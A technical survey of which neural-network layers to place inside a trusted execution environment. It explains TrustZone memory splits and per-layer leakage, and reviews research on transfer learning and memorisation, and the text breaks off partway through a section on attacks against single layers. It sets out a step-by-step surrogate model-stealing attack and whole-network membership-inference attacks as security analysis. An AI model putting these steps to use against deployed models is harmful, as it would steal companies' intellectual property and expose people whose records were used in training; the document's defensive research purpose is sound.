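# Choosing which neural network layers to shield inside a trusted execution environment

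## How a network is split between secure and ordinary memory, and what an attacker still sees

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the device, including the operating system, cannot read or alter, and neither can the device's owner. Companies that ship neural networks on phones, cameras and sensors use TEEs to keep those networks private on hardware the companies do not control. The secure area is often too small or too slow for a whole network, so designers put part of the network inside and leave the rest in ordinary memory, where an attacker can read it. The layers or weights inside are the shielded part, those outside are the exposed part, and the choice of which go inside is the placement.

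Researchers have proposed shielding the layers nearest the output, the layers nearest the input, layers in the middle, the largest weights, or parts chosen by a measured score. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it arises because researchers are protecting different things against different attackers.

### Layers, weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights (numbers that training has fixed), adds some further numbers called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function. The result is the layer's activation, which becomes the input to the next layer. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, an early system for splitting networks on small devices, write this as

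$$a^{l} = f(w^{l}a^{l-1} + b^{l})$$

where $w^l$ and $b^l$ are the weights and biases of layer $l$, $f$ is the non-linear function, and $a^0$ is the input itself, for instance a photograph. The final layer produces logits, one raw score for each class the network can name. In a language model there is one logit for each token, the word fragments in which the model reads and writes. A last step turns logits into probabilities.

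Training sets the weights. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the answer is (the loss, $\mathcal{L}$), and computes the gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. It then moves every weight a small step against its gradient: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the step size.

Exposing gradients is dangerous because they depend on the example that produced them. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who reads the gradients from a private example, then adjusts a random input until its gradients match. The adjusted input ends up close to the private example. A device that only runs a trained network doesn't need to compute gradients, but an attacker who has all the weights can compute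 them for any example.

### Two worlds on one chip

TrustZone is the TEE built into Arm processors and the common one in phones and embedded devices. The processor runs in one of two states. In the normal world, it runs the ordinary operating system and all the user's apps. In the secure world, it runs a small separate operating system and a few trusted applications. A program in the normal world can enter secure code only by issuing a special instruction that hands control to software called the secure monitor, which switches the processor to the secure world.

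Memory is divided in the same way. Every memory access carries an extra bit that marks it as secure or non-secure, and the hardware blocks non-secure accesses to secure memory. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *TZ-LLM* that the controller that does this blocking can guard only eight regions, each an unbroken stretch of physical memory, which matters for large models. Device makers therefore tend to set secure memory aside when the device starts, before other programs have fragmented the space. TrustZone can also assign peripherals to the secure world, so a camera or microphone can feed a trusted application without exposing the data to the ordinary operating system.

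Much of the research on servers uses Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which let each program create its own protected enclave and leave the operating system's kernel outside. By contrast, Duy, Noh and colleagues point out in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) that TrustZone's secure world includes its own kernel, so anyone relying on it has to trust everything that runs there.

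DarkneTZ runs a split network on this hardware. An ordinary application holds layers 1 to $l$ and computes them in normal memory. It then writes the activation of layer $l$ to a buffer shared by both worlds and calls the trusted application. The trusted application handles the remaining layers, which stay encrypted on disk until it decrypts them with a key from secure storage. It finishes the computation in secure memory and returns the answer through the shared buffer.

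### Why designers shield only part of a network

The most obvious reason to split a network is that secure memory is small. The HiKey 960 board on which Mo and colleagues tested DarkneTZ has 4 GB of memory, of which 16 MiB is secure and 14 MiB is available to the trusted application. One of the image classifiers they ran, ResNet-50, takes up 87 MB, and another 159 MB. Ait Messaoud and colleagues put the secure memory that a TrustZone application can use at only 3–5 MB. Microcontrollers have far less, only tens of kilobytes according to *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), while even compact networks need orders of magnitude more.

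Speed is the other usual reason for shielding only part of a network. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, report that shielding a whole network can slow it down by up to 50 times. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 language models entirely inside Intel's processor-based TEEs and lost under 10% of throughput compared with the same kind of processor without protection. Most of the 50-fold slowdown therefore seems to come from the lack of a graphics processor (GPU), which older TEEs could not include, rather than from isolation itself.

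Security is another reason to keep things out of the TEE. The designer has to trust every line of code in the secure world, which also holds things like encryption keys and the software that checks the device at startup. Kiri and colleagues object to any partial shielding for this reason. They argue that even one shielded layer requires a whole inference engine in the secure world, and a bug in that engine could endanger everything else there.

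### Whole-model shielding in 2026

The constraint has largely gone on servers. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the TEE from the main processor onto the GPU, encrypts the links between chips, and releases its session keys only after the software and hardware pass checks. Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4–8% on the H100, an older GPU of this kind. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a loss on the newer B200 of about 1–3% in a well-configured system, and 30–40% with badly suited software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, but the independent H100 figures are fairly close to their lower range.

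NVIDIA's confidential computing technology is in its third generation with the Rubin architecture, according to the company's *Confidential AI Solutions*. In October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that it lets frontier developers run models on dedicated servers belonging to cloud providers and other businesses while keeping the model and data protected. In an NVIDIA reference design, the model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights even on a customer's own premises.

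None of this helps on a machine without such a GPU. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) cite the limited availability of these GPUs as one reason partial shielding remains the mainstream approach for language models on hardware the provider does not manage.

Splitting a network is less necessary than it was, even on small devices. Wang and colleagues ran whole language models inside TrustZone on an Orange Pi, a single-board computer with a phone-class chip. Their system enlarges the secure memory when the model starts, releases it afterwards, and loads each set of weights shortly before the computation uses it. It also lets the secure world use the chip's neural accelerator. Without that accelerator, Llama-3-8B needed 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. With both changes, the first token took 5–28% longer on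 average to arrive than in a comparable system outside the TEE, and later tokens came 1–5% more slowly. For microcontrollers, Kiri and colleagues use a small amount of secure-world code to isolate a region of ordinary memory and run the network there, which adds 0.07% to the running time.

Both are research prototypes that change the software underneath the application, which an app developer usually cannot do on a phone already in use. The choice of which layers to shield therefore still matters, mostly on small devices whose secure memory is fixed at a few megabytes or less.

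### One input through four layers

Suppose an image classifier has four layers and an attacker can read everything in ordinary memory. With one cut, the designer shields layer 4 and leaves layers 1 to 3 exposed. With two cuts, the designer shields layers 1 and 4 and leaves layers 2 and 3 exposed.

| Stage | One cut (layer 4 shielded) | Two cuts (layers 1 and 4 shielded) |
|---|---|---|
| Input photograph | Attacker reads it | Hidden, if it arrives encrypted or from a secure camera |
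| Layer 1 | Attacker reads weights and activation | Weights hidden; attacker reads the activation as it leaves the TEE |
| Layer 2 | Attacker reads weights and activation | Attacker reads weights and activation |
| Layer 3 | Attacker reads weights and activation | Attacker reads weights and activation |
| Layer 4 | Weights and logits hidden | Weights and logits hidden |
| Answer | Attacker reads the label | Attacker reads the label, unless the TEE encrypts it for the user |

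As the row for layer 1 shows, shielding a layer hides its weights and internal arithmetic, but if the next layer is exposed, the activation has to come out in readable form. An attacker may be able to reconstruct the photograph from an activation early in the network. If the attacker also chooses the photographs, they have matching inputs and outputs for the hidden layer. When that layer only multiplies and adds, and has $n$ inputs, they can recover its weights and biases with ordinary linear algebra after $n+1$ suitably chosen inputs. The usual non-linear function, ReLU, does little to stop this. It replaces negative numbers with zero but leaves positive ones unchanged, so each positive output still gives the attacker an exact equation in the hidden weights.

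Layer 4 is better protected. The attacker can read its input, and can even write their own activation into the shared buffer, but the only output they see is a label, which carries much less information than a full activation. This holds only as long as the designer keeps the logits in secure memory.

Splitting the network at a second point also slows it down, because data has to be copied between secure and ordinary memory more often. DarkneTZ supports only one unbroken run of shielded layers. Ait Messaoud and colleagues built GradSec partly to lift that restriction, so that a designer can shield both ends of a network without shielding the middle.

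If the device also trains the network, the trusted application in DarkneTZ computes the gradient of the loss and passes it to the ordinary application, which needs it to update the exposed layers. With one cut, the attacker then reads the gradients of layers 1 to 3 as well as everything in the table.

### Three aims and their attackers

Among attackers' aims, model stealing gets the most attention. The attacker wants a working copy of a private network (the victim model) that performs the task about as well, without the cost of developing it. In the usual scenario, the attacker owns the phone or camera. Mo and colleagues also allow for malicious apps and a compromised operating system. All three have complete control of the normal world and none of the secure world. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that about half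 of the proposed defences address intellectual property theft, compared with roughly a quarter of the attack papers.

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular example was in the network's training data. If the network was trained on hospital records, a correct guess can reveal that somebody was a patient. The attacker may well be the same device owner with the same access, but the people the attack could harm are those in the training set, who may have no connection with the device.

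Hiding the user's input is usually a concern when the user sends it, for example as a photograph, to a network in a data centre. The attacker is then the cloud host or someone who has broken into the host's machines. The host may own the model and know every weight in it, in which case keeping the weights secret does not protect the user. Mo and colleagues describe an earlier cloud design in which the user encrypts the image and the server decrypts it only inside a TEE that holds the first few layers. A phone's owner is normally also its user, so input on a phone mainly needs protection from malware.

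These aims can conflict. Mo and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that the first layers carry more information about the particular input and the last layers more about who was in the training set. A designer who can shield only one layer may have to choose which information to protect.

### The surrogate attack, step by step

To test whether a placement stops theft, researchers try to build a copy of the victim network, called the surrogate model, from what the placement leaves exposed. The attack relies on many private networks having a public ancestor, a pretrained network that a company downloads and trains further on its own data. Zhang and colleagues ran this attack.

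1. Identify the architecture. The attacker works out the number and type of layers from the exposed part and from the victim's answers.
2. Take a public ancestor. The attacker downloads a public pretrained network with the same or an equivalent architecture.
3. Copy in the exposed weights. Wherever the victim's weights are readable, they replace the public ones. The positions that belong to the shielded part keep the public weights as stand-ins.
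4. Query the victim. The attacker feeds it inputs of their own and records the labels it returns.
5. Train the surrogate on those inputs and labels, so that the stand-in weights adapt to the ones around them.
6. Run membership inference on the surrogate. The attacker trains a second, small classifier to tell members from non-members by the surrogate's confidence scores, then applies it to the examples they care about.

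The last step gets around the fact that the victim returns only labels, from which an attacker can learn little about whether an example was in the training set. The attacker can inspect every number in the surrogate, and may find traces of the training set there if copying the exposed weights has carried any across.

Zhang and colleagues limited the attacker's queries to less than 1% of the training set's size. For CIFAR-100, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images, that means fewer than 500 queries. Stealing a model through its answers alone usually takes tens of thousands, so if an attacker succeeds with so few queries, most of that success comes from the exposed weights.

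The procedure requires a suitable public ancestor. Saini and colleagues make the same point about earlier attacks on partial shielding. If a company trained its network from scratch on private data, the attacker would have much poorer stand-ins at step 3, so results from fine-tuned image classifiers may overstate the company's risk.

### The black-box baseline

No placement can reduce the attacker's success to zero, because a useful model has to give answers. The fair comparison is the black-box baseline, which is the attacker's success against a victim that sits entirely inside the TEE and returns only labels. In that case, the attacker can still download the public ancestor, send queries and train a surrogate, but can't carry out step 3. At the other extreme, with no shield, the attacker copies the victim.

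Zhang and colleagues compared fully shielded and unshielded networks across twelve combinations of three image classifiers and four datasets. When the victim was fully shielded, the surrogate classified between 11% and 49% of test images correctly. With nothing shielded, it classified between 57% and 96% correctly, on average about 4.3 times the fully shielded baseline, and the partial placements they tested gave results close to the unshielded ones. For membership inference, the baseline was 50%, equivalent to random guessing, because half of the test examples were members.

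These baselines depend on the attacker's query budget and on the model returning only labels. A larger budget would presumably raise the baseline for stealing and make every placement look better by comparison. Zhang and colleagues defend the label-only assumption with a check of 24 popular Android apps, all of which showed users a label and kept the confidence scores internal. An app that displays probabilities reveals more, however much of the model it shields. Kiri and colleagues treat the remaining leak through answers as a separate problem and have the model's provider authorise a limited number of runs.

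All of this assumes that the TEE does not leak. Zhang and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from by-products of a computation such as its timing or memory access pattern, and Saini and colleagues treat the TEE as a secure black box. However, Duy and colleagues survey a range of side-channel attacks on real TEEs, including some aimed specifically at machine learning. Wang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on memory, because TrustZone does not require devices to encrypt it. Assuming no leaks is reasonable for comparing placements, since a leak of secure memory would hurt any of them, but it is riskier for a company deciding whether to ship a valuable model on someone else's device.

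## What transfer learning shows about where a model's specific knowledge sits

Designers deciding which layers to shield often start from the claim that a network's early layers are general and its final layers are specific to its task. If so, an attacker can get good substitutes for the early layers from the network's public ancestor, and the designer should use secure memory for the final ones. The claim comes from research on transfer learning, in which engineers train a network on one task and reuse part of it for another. That research broadly supports the claim for image classifiers, but it also shows that a task-specific layer may be easy to replace and that private knowledge sometimes sits near the input.

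### Copying the first layers of a network

Networks trained on photographs nearly always learn similar first layers, with filters that respond to edges at particular angles (Gabor filters) or to blobs of colour. This happens even when the datasets and training objectives differ. The last layer is specific to its task because each of its outputs stands for one class in that task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how general or specific the layers in between are.

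Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each, with about 645,000 images per half. They then copied the first $n$ layers of network A, froze them so that training could not change them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the result was as accurate as a network trained wholly on B, the copied layers were general enough to serve both tasks. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from network B. They ran both procedures for every $n$ from 1 to 7.

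The network trained wholly on B classified 62.5% of test images correctly. The table compares the others with it.

| Layers copied and frozen | Copied from B (same task) | Copied from A (new task) | Main cause of the loss on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss | – |
| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | Separated layers |
| 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Clear loss | Separated layers |
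| 6 or 7 | Little or no loss | Clear loss, about 8 percentage points by layer 7 | Specific features |

The losses in the second column were unexpected because the copied layers came from a network that had already learned the same task. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the losses to co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had adjusted to each other during training, and training new upper layers on top of frozen lower ones did not recover that arrangement. When six or seven layers were copied, only one or two had to be relearned, which was easy.

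How specific a layer is also depends on the tasks being compared. When the team put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other, the accuracy loss with seven copied layers rose from 8 to 25 percentage points. More of a company's network is therefore likely to be specific if its task is very different from anything in the training data of the public model it started from.

The control networks closely resemble an attack on a victim model whose final layers are shielded, where the copied layers correspond to the exposed ones. Replacements for the last one or two layers worked almost as well as the originals. When the team also kept training the copied layers, as an attacker could, the performance loss from broken co-adaptation disappeared wherever they had split the network. These results count against shielding only the final layers and against relying on co-adaptation to protect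 the middle ones. However, the replacements were trained on 645,000 labelled images, while the surrogate attack on CIFAR-100 used fewer than 500 queries. With so few queries, even one or two layers might be hard to replace.

Calling a layer "general" means that an attacker can find it elsewhere, but the network still needs it. When Yosinski and colleagues used random weights for the first three or more layers and trained only the rest, accuracy fell to near chance.

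### Four properties of a layer

Arguments about placement tend to run four properties together.

| Property | A layer has it if | What it means for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the task | It differs from the matching layer of the public ancestor | The attacker cannot download it |
| Important to accuracy | The network fails when the layer is replaced and nothing else changes | The attacker cannot ignore it |
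| Hard to relearn | Training a good replacement takes many examples | The attacker needs many queries |
| A store of memorised examples | It changes the answers for particular training examples without helping on new ones | Exposing it may reveal who was in the training set |

To prevent model stealing, a designer wants to shield layers with the first three properties together. The fourth mainly concerns membership inference.

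A very small network is enough to separate them. Suppose a public network takes two brightness readings, $x_1$ from the left and $x_2$ from the right, and names the brighter side. Its first layer applies ReLU to each reading, and its last layer combines the results into a score $s$. A positive score means "left" and a negative one means "right". A company fine-tunes the network to name the darker side instead, which changes only the last layer:

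$$s_{\text{public}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad s_{\text{victim}} = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

The victim's last layer is specific and important, because replacing its weights with the public ones makes every answer wrong. It is also very easy to relearn. An attacker who sends the readings $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ gets the opposite of the public network's answer both times, and can recover the victim's network by flipping the two signs. The first layer is just as important, but shielding it would achieve nothing because the public network has the same first layer.

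Suppose that ordinary readings lie between 0 and 1, but the training set also contained one odd pair, $(5, 4)$, wrongly labelled "left". The victim scores this pair $-1$, which means "right". Training could make the victim match the wrong label by adding a third unit to the first layer, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 8)$, which equals 1 for the odd pair and 0 for every ordinary one. A weight of 2 on this unit in the last layer raises the odd pair's score to $+1$. The unit stores a single training example, and its input weights and bias are in the first layer, where an attacker could read them if the designer had shielded only the last layer.

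### Resetting one layer at a time

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested which layers are important in real networks. They trained image classifiers, reset one layer to the random values it had before training, and measured accuracy without retraining. They called the layer critical if accuracy collapsed and ambient if it barely changed.

In a small network with three hidden layers, trained to read handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical, and resetting any of the others did little harm. VGG networks, an older and deeper type of image classifier, were similar, with sensitive layers near the input and robust ones near the output. This is the reverse of what a designer would expect if they assumed that the most specific layers were also the most important.

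In ResNets, by contrast, the critical layers were spread through the network, and most single blocks mattered little. Most blocks in a ResNet add their result to their own input, and this shortcut lets information pass a block almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, resetting one block raised the error rate on average from 8.4% to 9.8% in a ResNet-50 and from 8.5% to 8.7% in the deeper ResNet-152. On the harder ImageNet task, the ResNet-50's error rose from 34.7% to 38.5%. These averages exclude the first block of each stage, where the size of the data changes and there is no plain shortcut.

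In the handwriting network, the damage from resetting a layer had no obvious relation to how far training had moved its weights, so the size of that change was a poor guide to the layer's importance. When Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset all the ambient layers at once, most of the deeper networks did badly, even though each of those layers was robust on its own. With a careful choice, such as every other block, the researchers could still reset about half. A designer who tests layers one at a time could therefore underrate a group of layers whose combined loss would hurt an attacker.

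These networks were trained from scratch, and the reset used each layer's own starting values, which an attacker would not normally have. In the handwriting network, replacing any layer's weights with new random values ruined accuracy, even for layers that could be reset without much harm. An attacker is better off against a fine-tuned victim model, because its starting values are the weights of the public model it was fine-tuned from.

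### What a fine-tuned network shares with its ancestor

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 separately on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick hand drawings, with 50,000 images for each. When they reset parts of the X-ray network to their ImageNet values, the pattern was much like the one for networks trained from scratch, except that the final classifier became critical. This is expected because the ImageNet model has no classifier for lung diseases and this layer had started from random values. An attacker would have no useful substitute for it either.

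They then compared each part of the fine-tuned network with the same part of the original network. They used centred kernel alignment, which is 1 if two layers arrange a set of images in the same way and close to 0 if their arrangements are unrelated.

| Part of the network, from input to output | Similarity to ancestor, chest X-rays | Similarity to ancestor, clip art |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.62 | 0.33 |
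| Stage 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Stage 2 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stage 3 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Stage 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The X-ray column fits the general-to-specific account very well. The clip-art column fits it until the last stage, which resembles the ancestor more than any other part of the network does. This may be because clip art shows everyday objects, many of them like those in ImageNet, in an unfamiliar style. The network would then need to change how it processes the image more than the concepts it represents at the end.

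In both cases fine-tuning moved the weights a fairly short distance. The clip-art network ended up 157 from its ancestor, compared with 812 for a network trained on the same images from scratch. For X-rays the distances were 237 and 598. Two fine-tuned networks differed more in the layers nearer the output, and those layers also tolerated less random noise in their weights, which again supports the usual account.

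The team also fine-tuned two copies of the ancestor separately and blended their weights in various proportions. Accuracy stayed about the same at every proportion, whereas blends of two networks trained from scratch did much worse than either network alone. Networks with the same ancestor evidently stay in the same region of possible weights. This probably helps the surrogate attack, which starts from a similar mixture.

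### When the early layers hold the difference

The clip-art result suggests that which layers hold a model's specific knowledge depends on what has changed between the public task and the private one. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They trained a classifier on one dataset, then adapted it to a changed version of that dataset using a small number of new images. In each run they retrained one block of layers and froze the rest.

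| What changed | Dataset | Accuracy before adapting | All layers retrained | Best single block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality (blur, noise, frost) | CIFAR-C | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| Image quality | ImageNet-C | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| Kinds of object within each class | Living-17 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle |
| Kinds of object within each class | Entity-30 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
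| Labels reversed (0 becomes 9, and so on) | CIFAR-Flip | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| Link between bird type and background | Waterbirds | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| Link between hair colour and gender | CelebA | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

CIFAR-Flip is a full-sized version of the brightness example. The original last layer gives the wrong answer every time, but retraining only that layer raises accuracy to 93.8%.

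Lee and colleagues also proved why the location matters, for a two-layer network $f(x) = v^{\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(Bx)$. Suppose the inputs change from $x$ to $Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and the correct answers stay the same. Replacing the first layer with $BA^{-1}$ undoes the change exactly, but replacing the last layer may not. For example, if $A$ reverses every sign and the hidden values were all positive, they become negative, and the last layer receives only zeros from ReLU. Now suppose the inputs stay the same and the correct answers are multiplied by $t$. Replacing the last layer with $tv$ solves the problem. If $t$ is $-1$ and the weights in $v$ are all positive, no new first layer can solve it, because the network's output is never negative.

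A company's private knowledge could therefore well be in the early layers of its model. If the company has adapted a public model to an unusual sensor, such as a thermal camera, and the objects to recognise are the same as before, the early layers may be what an attacker lacks. However, the experiments show where a small amount of retraining works best, and ordinary fine-tuning of all the layers may make its main changes elsewhere.

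In another experiment, the team added noise to one part of a trained ResNet-26 and then retrained one part. This comes close to measuring how hard each part is to relearn.

| Part retrained | Accuracy after noise in the first block | Accuracy after noise in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 91.8% |
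| All layers | 87.8% | 91.3% |

Retraining the block just before the last layer fully made up for damage to the last layer. Retraining a later block could not make up for damage to the first layer, and even retraining everything left a gap of several points. This suggests that early layers are harder to replace for an attacker who has to start from a damaged model. But such an attacker usually also has the early layers of the public model from which the victim model was derived, so whether this difficulty protects the victim depends on how closely its early layers match the public ones.

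### Where networks keep memorised examples

A claim related to the general-to-specific one is that early layers learn general patterns and the last few layers memorise individual examples. Researchers had based this partly on the finding that a mislabelled image's assigned label can be read only from the activations of the last few layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the claim in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They gave random wrong labels to 10% of the training images in three standard datasets. A network can reproduce these labels only by memorising them, so the share it reproduces measures memorisation.

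They first added up the gradients in each layer separately for the mislabelled and correctly labelled images. The mislabelled tenth contributed about as much as all the other images together, throughout the network and not especially in the last layer. They then rewound single layers to their weights from earlier in training. Until the 30th pass through the data, the networks reproduced the wrong labels for fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images, yet resetting a final layer to its weights from before then hardly affected their predictions for those images.

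Maini and colleagues then ran the test most relevant to shielding. They reset one layer to its starting values, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the reset layer had not been retrained on those images, so the information must have been in the other layers. They point out that if the wrong labels don't come back, the test can't show that the reset layer stored them, because retraining may have found a different solution.

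An attacker who retrains a shielded layer is in a similar position, but uses other images and the victim's own labels instead of the real training set. Shielding one layer may therefore leave most of what the network has memorised exposed. Membership inference can also exploit small differences in confidence on ordinary, correctly labelled examples, so judging how well a shield works against it requires measuring each layer's membership leakage directly.

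Memorised information was concentrated in individual neurons rather than in particular layers. The team switched off the most influential neurons one by one until the network changed its answer for a given image. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, and the neurons were scattered over several layers. Switching off the neurons behind a mislabelled image also did less harm to the network's other answers than switching off those behind a correctly labelled one, much as with the third unit in the brightness example.

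The training procedure can also control where a network stores what it memorises. Maini and colleagues reserved some neurons for individual examples and switched them off after training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on mislabelled training images fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. A designer who wants to protect the training set might do better to remove such neurons than to shield them, although they did not test the method against membership inference.

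*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), a study of language models fine-tuned on 12 text-classification tasks, notes that researchers disagree about which layers memorise, and suggests that this may be because their experiments and definitions of memorisation differ.

### Which layers change when language models are fine-tuned

For language models, the best recent evidence concerns which layers fine-tuning changes. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,070 models fine-tuned from 12 base models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning changed the weights more in layers closer to the output. However, when the models were compared at each layer, larger weight changes were most strongly linked to accuracy gains about 60% of the way from input to output, not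 in the layers that changed most.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same split in the OLMo2 and Mistral model families. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones. But when the team fine-tuned only a fifth of the layers at a time, tuning the middle layers worked best. On a test of school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% after the team trained one intermediate segment, compared with 28% after they trained all layers. The smallest model scored 13.5% when they trained only the top segment, compared with 19% when they trained all layers.

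They also swapped groups of layers between the original and fine-tuned models, which is close to what an attacker does with a public ancestor. Swapping a fifth of the layers in the 13-billion-parameter model changed its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by no more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence about theft, because the original model presumably did about as well on MMLU as the fine-tuned one. A fair test would use a task on which the public model does badly.

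Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) examined importance more directly in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To find the connections each task depended on, they estimated how much the answer would change if a given connection carried activations from a corrupted input. The 400 highest-scoring connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of the performance. The distribution of these connections across layers was largely uncorrelated with where fine-tuning had changed the model most.

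Researchers disagree about whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning are the same for every task. According to *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), these layers are fixed for each model and can be identified before fine-tuning from sharp shifts in the model's representations. That would let a designer choose which layers to shield in advance. But Li and colleagues found that changes in attention patterns depended on both the task and the model. The two results may be compatible, since attention patterns are only one part of what a layer computes.

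The input end can also change a lot. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports the largest changes in the table that turns tokens into numbers and the output layer that scores tokens, followed by parts of layers 21 to 23. This is broadly what the surgical fine-tuning results would predict, since a new language changes the model's input as well as its output. The comparison may exaggerate the effect because it seems to use the total change in each matrix, which tends to be larger for bigger matrices, and these two matrices are usually among the biggest.

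TensorShield, a shielding system, picks layers by comparing the victim model with the public model it was built from. A designer who does the same therefore also needs to check that the task depends on the layers that differ. In a language model, shielding only the top layers could hide the largest changes but expose the middle layers, where changes correlate most closely with the gain in accuracy. None of these language-model studies withheld layers from an attacker and counted the queries needed to replace them, so they don't show how hard the middle layers would be to relearn.

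## Shielding the final layers to hide training-set membership

Mo and colleagues designed DarkneTZ mainly to stop membership inference, so they put the final layers in the TEE. Their tests strongly support this placement, but other tests on the same or similar networks support it much less, and an attacker can often rebuild a shielded final layer from the device's outputs.

### Why membership shows near the output

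A network usually does better on the examples it trained on than on new ones. In the DarkneTZ tests, an older image classifier called AlexNet classified 97.0% of its training images correctly but only 43.9% of new ones. Networks also tend to give higher confidence scores to training examples, so an attacker who sees a very confident correct answer can guess that the example was in the training set.

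*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) gives two reasons why this difference should grow towards the output. Early layers extract simple features, which look much the same in members and non-members. Later layers usually have more weights, so they can store more details of particular examples.

Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers*, tried to measure the exposure of each layer. They trained VGG-7, a small classifier with six convolutional layers and a fully connected one, on half of a dataset's training images. Call this private half $S$ and the other half $T$. They then took one layer at a time, froze the rest of the network, and fine-tuned that layer in two ways. Fine-tuning on $S$ alone pushes the layer to overfit to $S$, while fine-tuning on $S$ and $T$ together pushes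 it to treat them alike. For each version they calculated the generalisation error, which is the average loss on $T$ minus the average loss on $S$. If $\epsilon_s$ is the error after fine-tuning on $S$ alone and $\epsilon_b$ the error after fine-tuning on both, the layer's risk is

$$R = \frac{\epsilon_s - \epsilon_b}{\epsilon_s}$$

For example, if the errors are 1.0 and 0.4, the risk is 0.6.

The risk was lowest in the first layer and rose through the convolutional layers. It peaked in the last convolutional layer, at 0.63 for handwritten digits and for pictures of clothing, and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. That layer comes just before the final, fully connected layer, so a designer who followed this measure and could shield only one layer would choose the last convolutional layer rather than the final one.

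However, this measure shows how far a layer can overfit when it alone is retrained, which may differ from what the layer stored during ordinary training. Maini and colleagues found that networks usually kept their memorised wrong labels after any one layer was reset and retrained, which suggests that much of this information is spread across layers.

Direct attacks on individual layers show that leakage rises with depth. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) reports that the last layer leaks considerably more than the others, and that leakage grows with the number of training passes, especially at the output. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) also found higher attack accuracy at deeper layers. But how much the remaining layers leak once the last one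 is hidden matters more to a designer.

### The attack that reads every layer

Nasr and colleagues consider an attacker who has the whole network and a candidate example with its correct label. The attacker runs the example through the network, recording each layer's activation, the output and the loss, then backpropagates to get the gradient of the loss for each layer's weights. Training pushes the gradients of training examples towards zero, so small gradients suggest that the candidate was in the training set.

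Small neural networks extract features from each of these sources, and a final network combines them into one membership score. The attacker trains this attack model on examples whose membership they already know. For CIFAR-100, these were 25,000 members, half of the victim's training set, and 5,000 non-members. Assuming the attacker knows this many members is generous, but Nasr and colleagues got almost the same accuracy on AlexNet (75.0%) with a version that needs no known members.

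They also ran the attack on single layers of AlexNet. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

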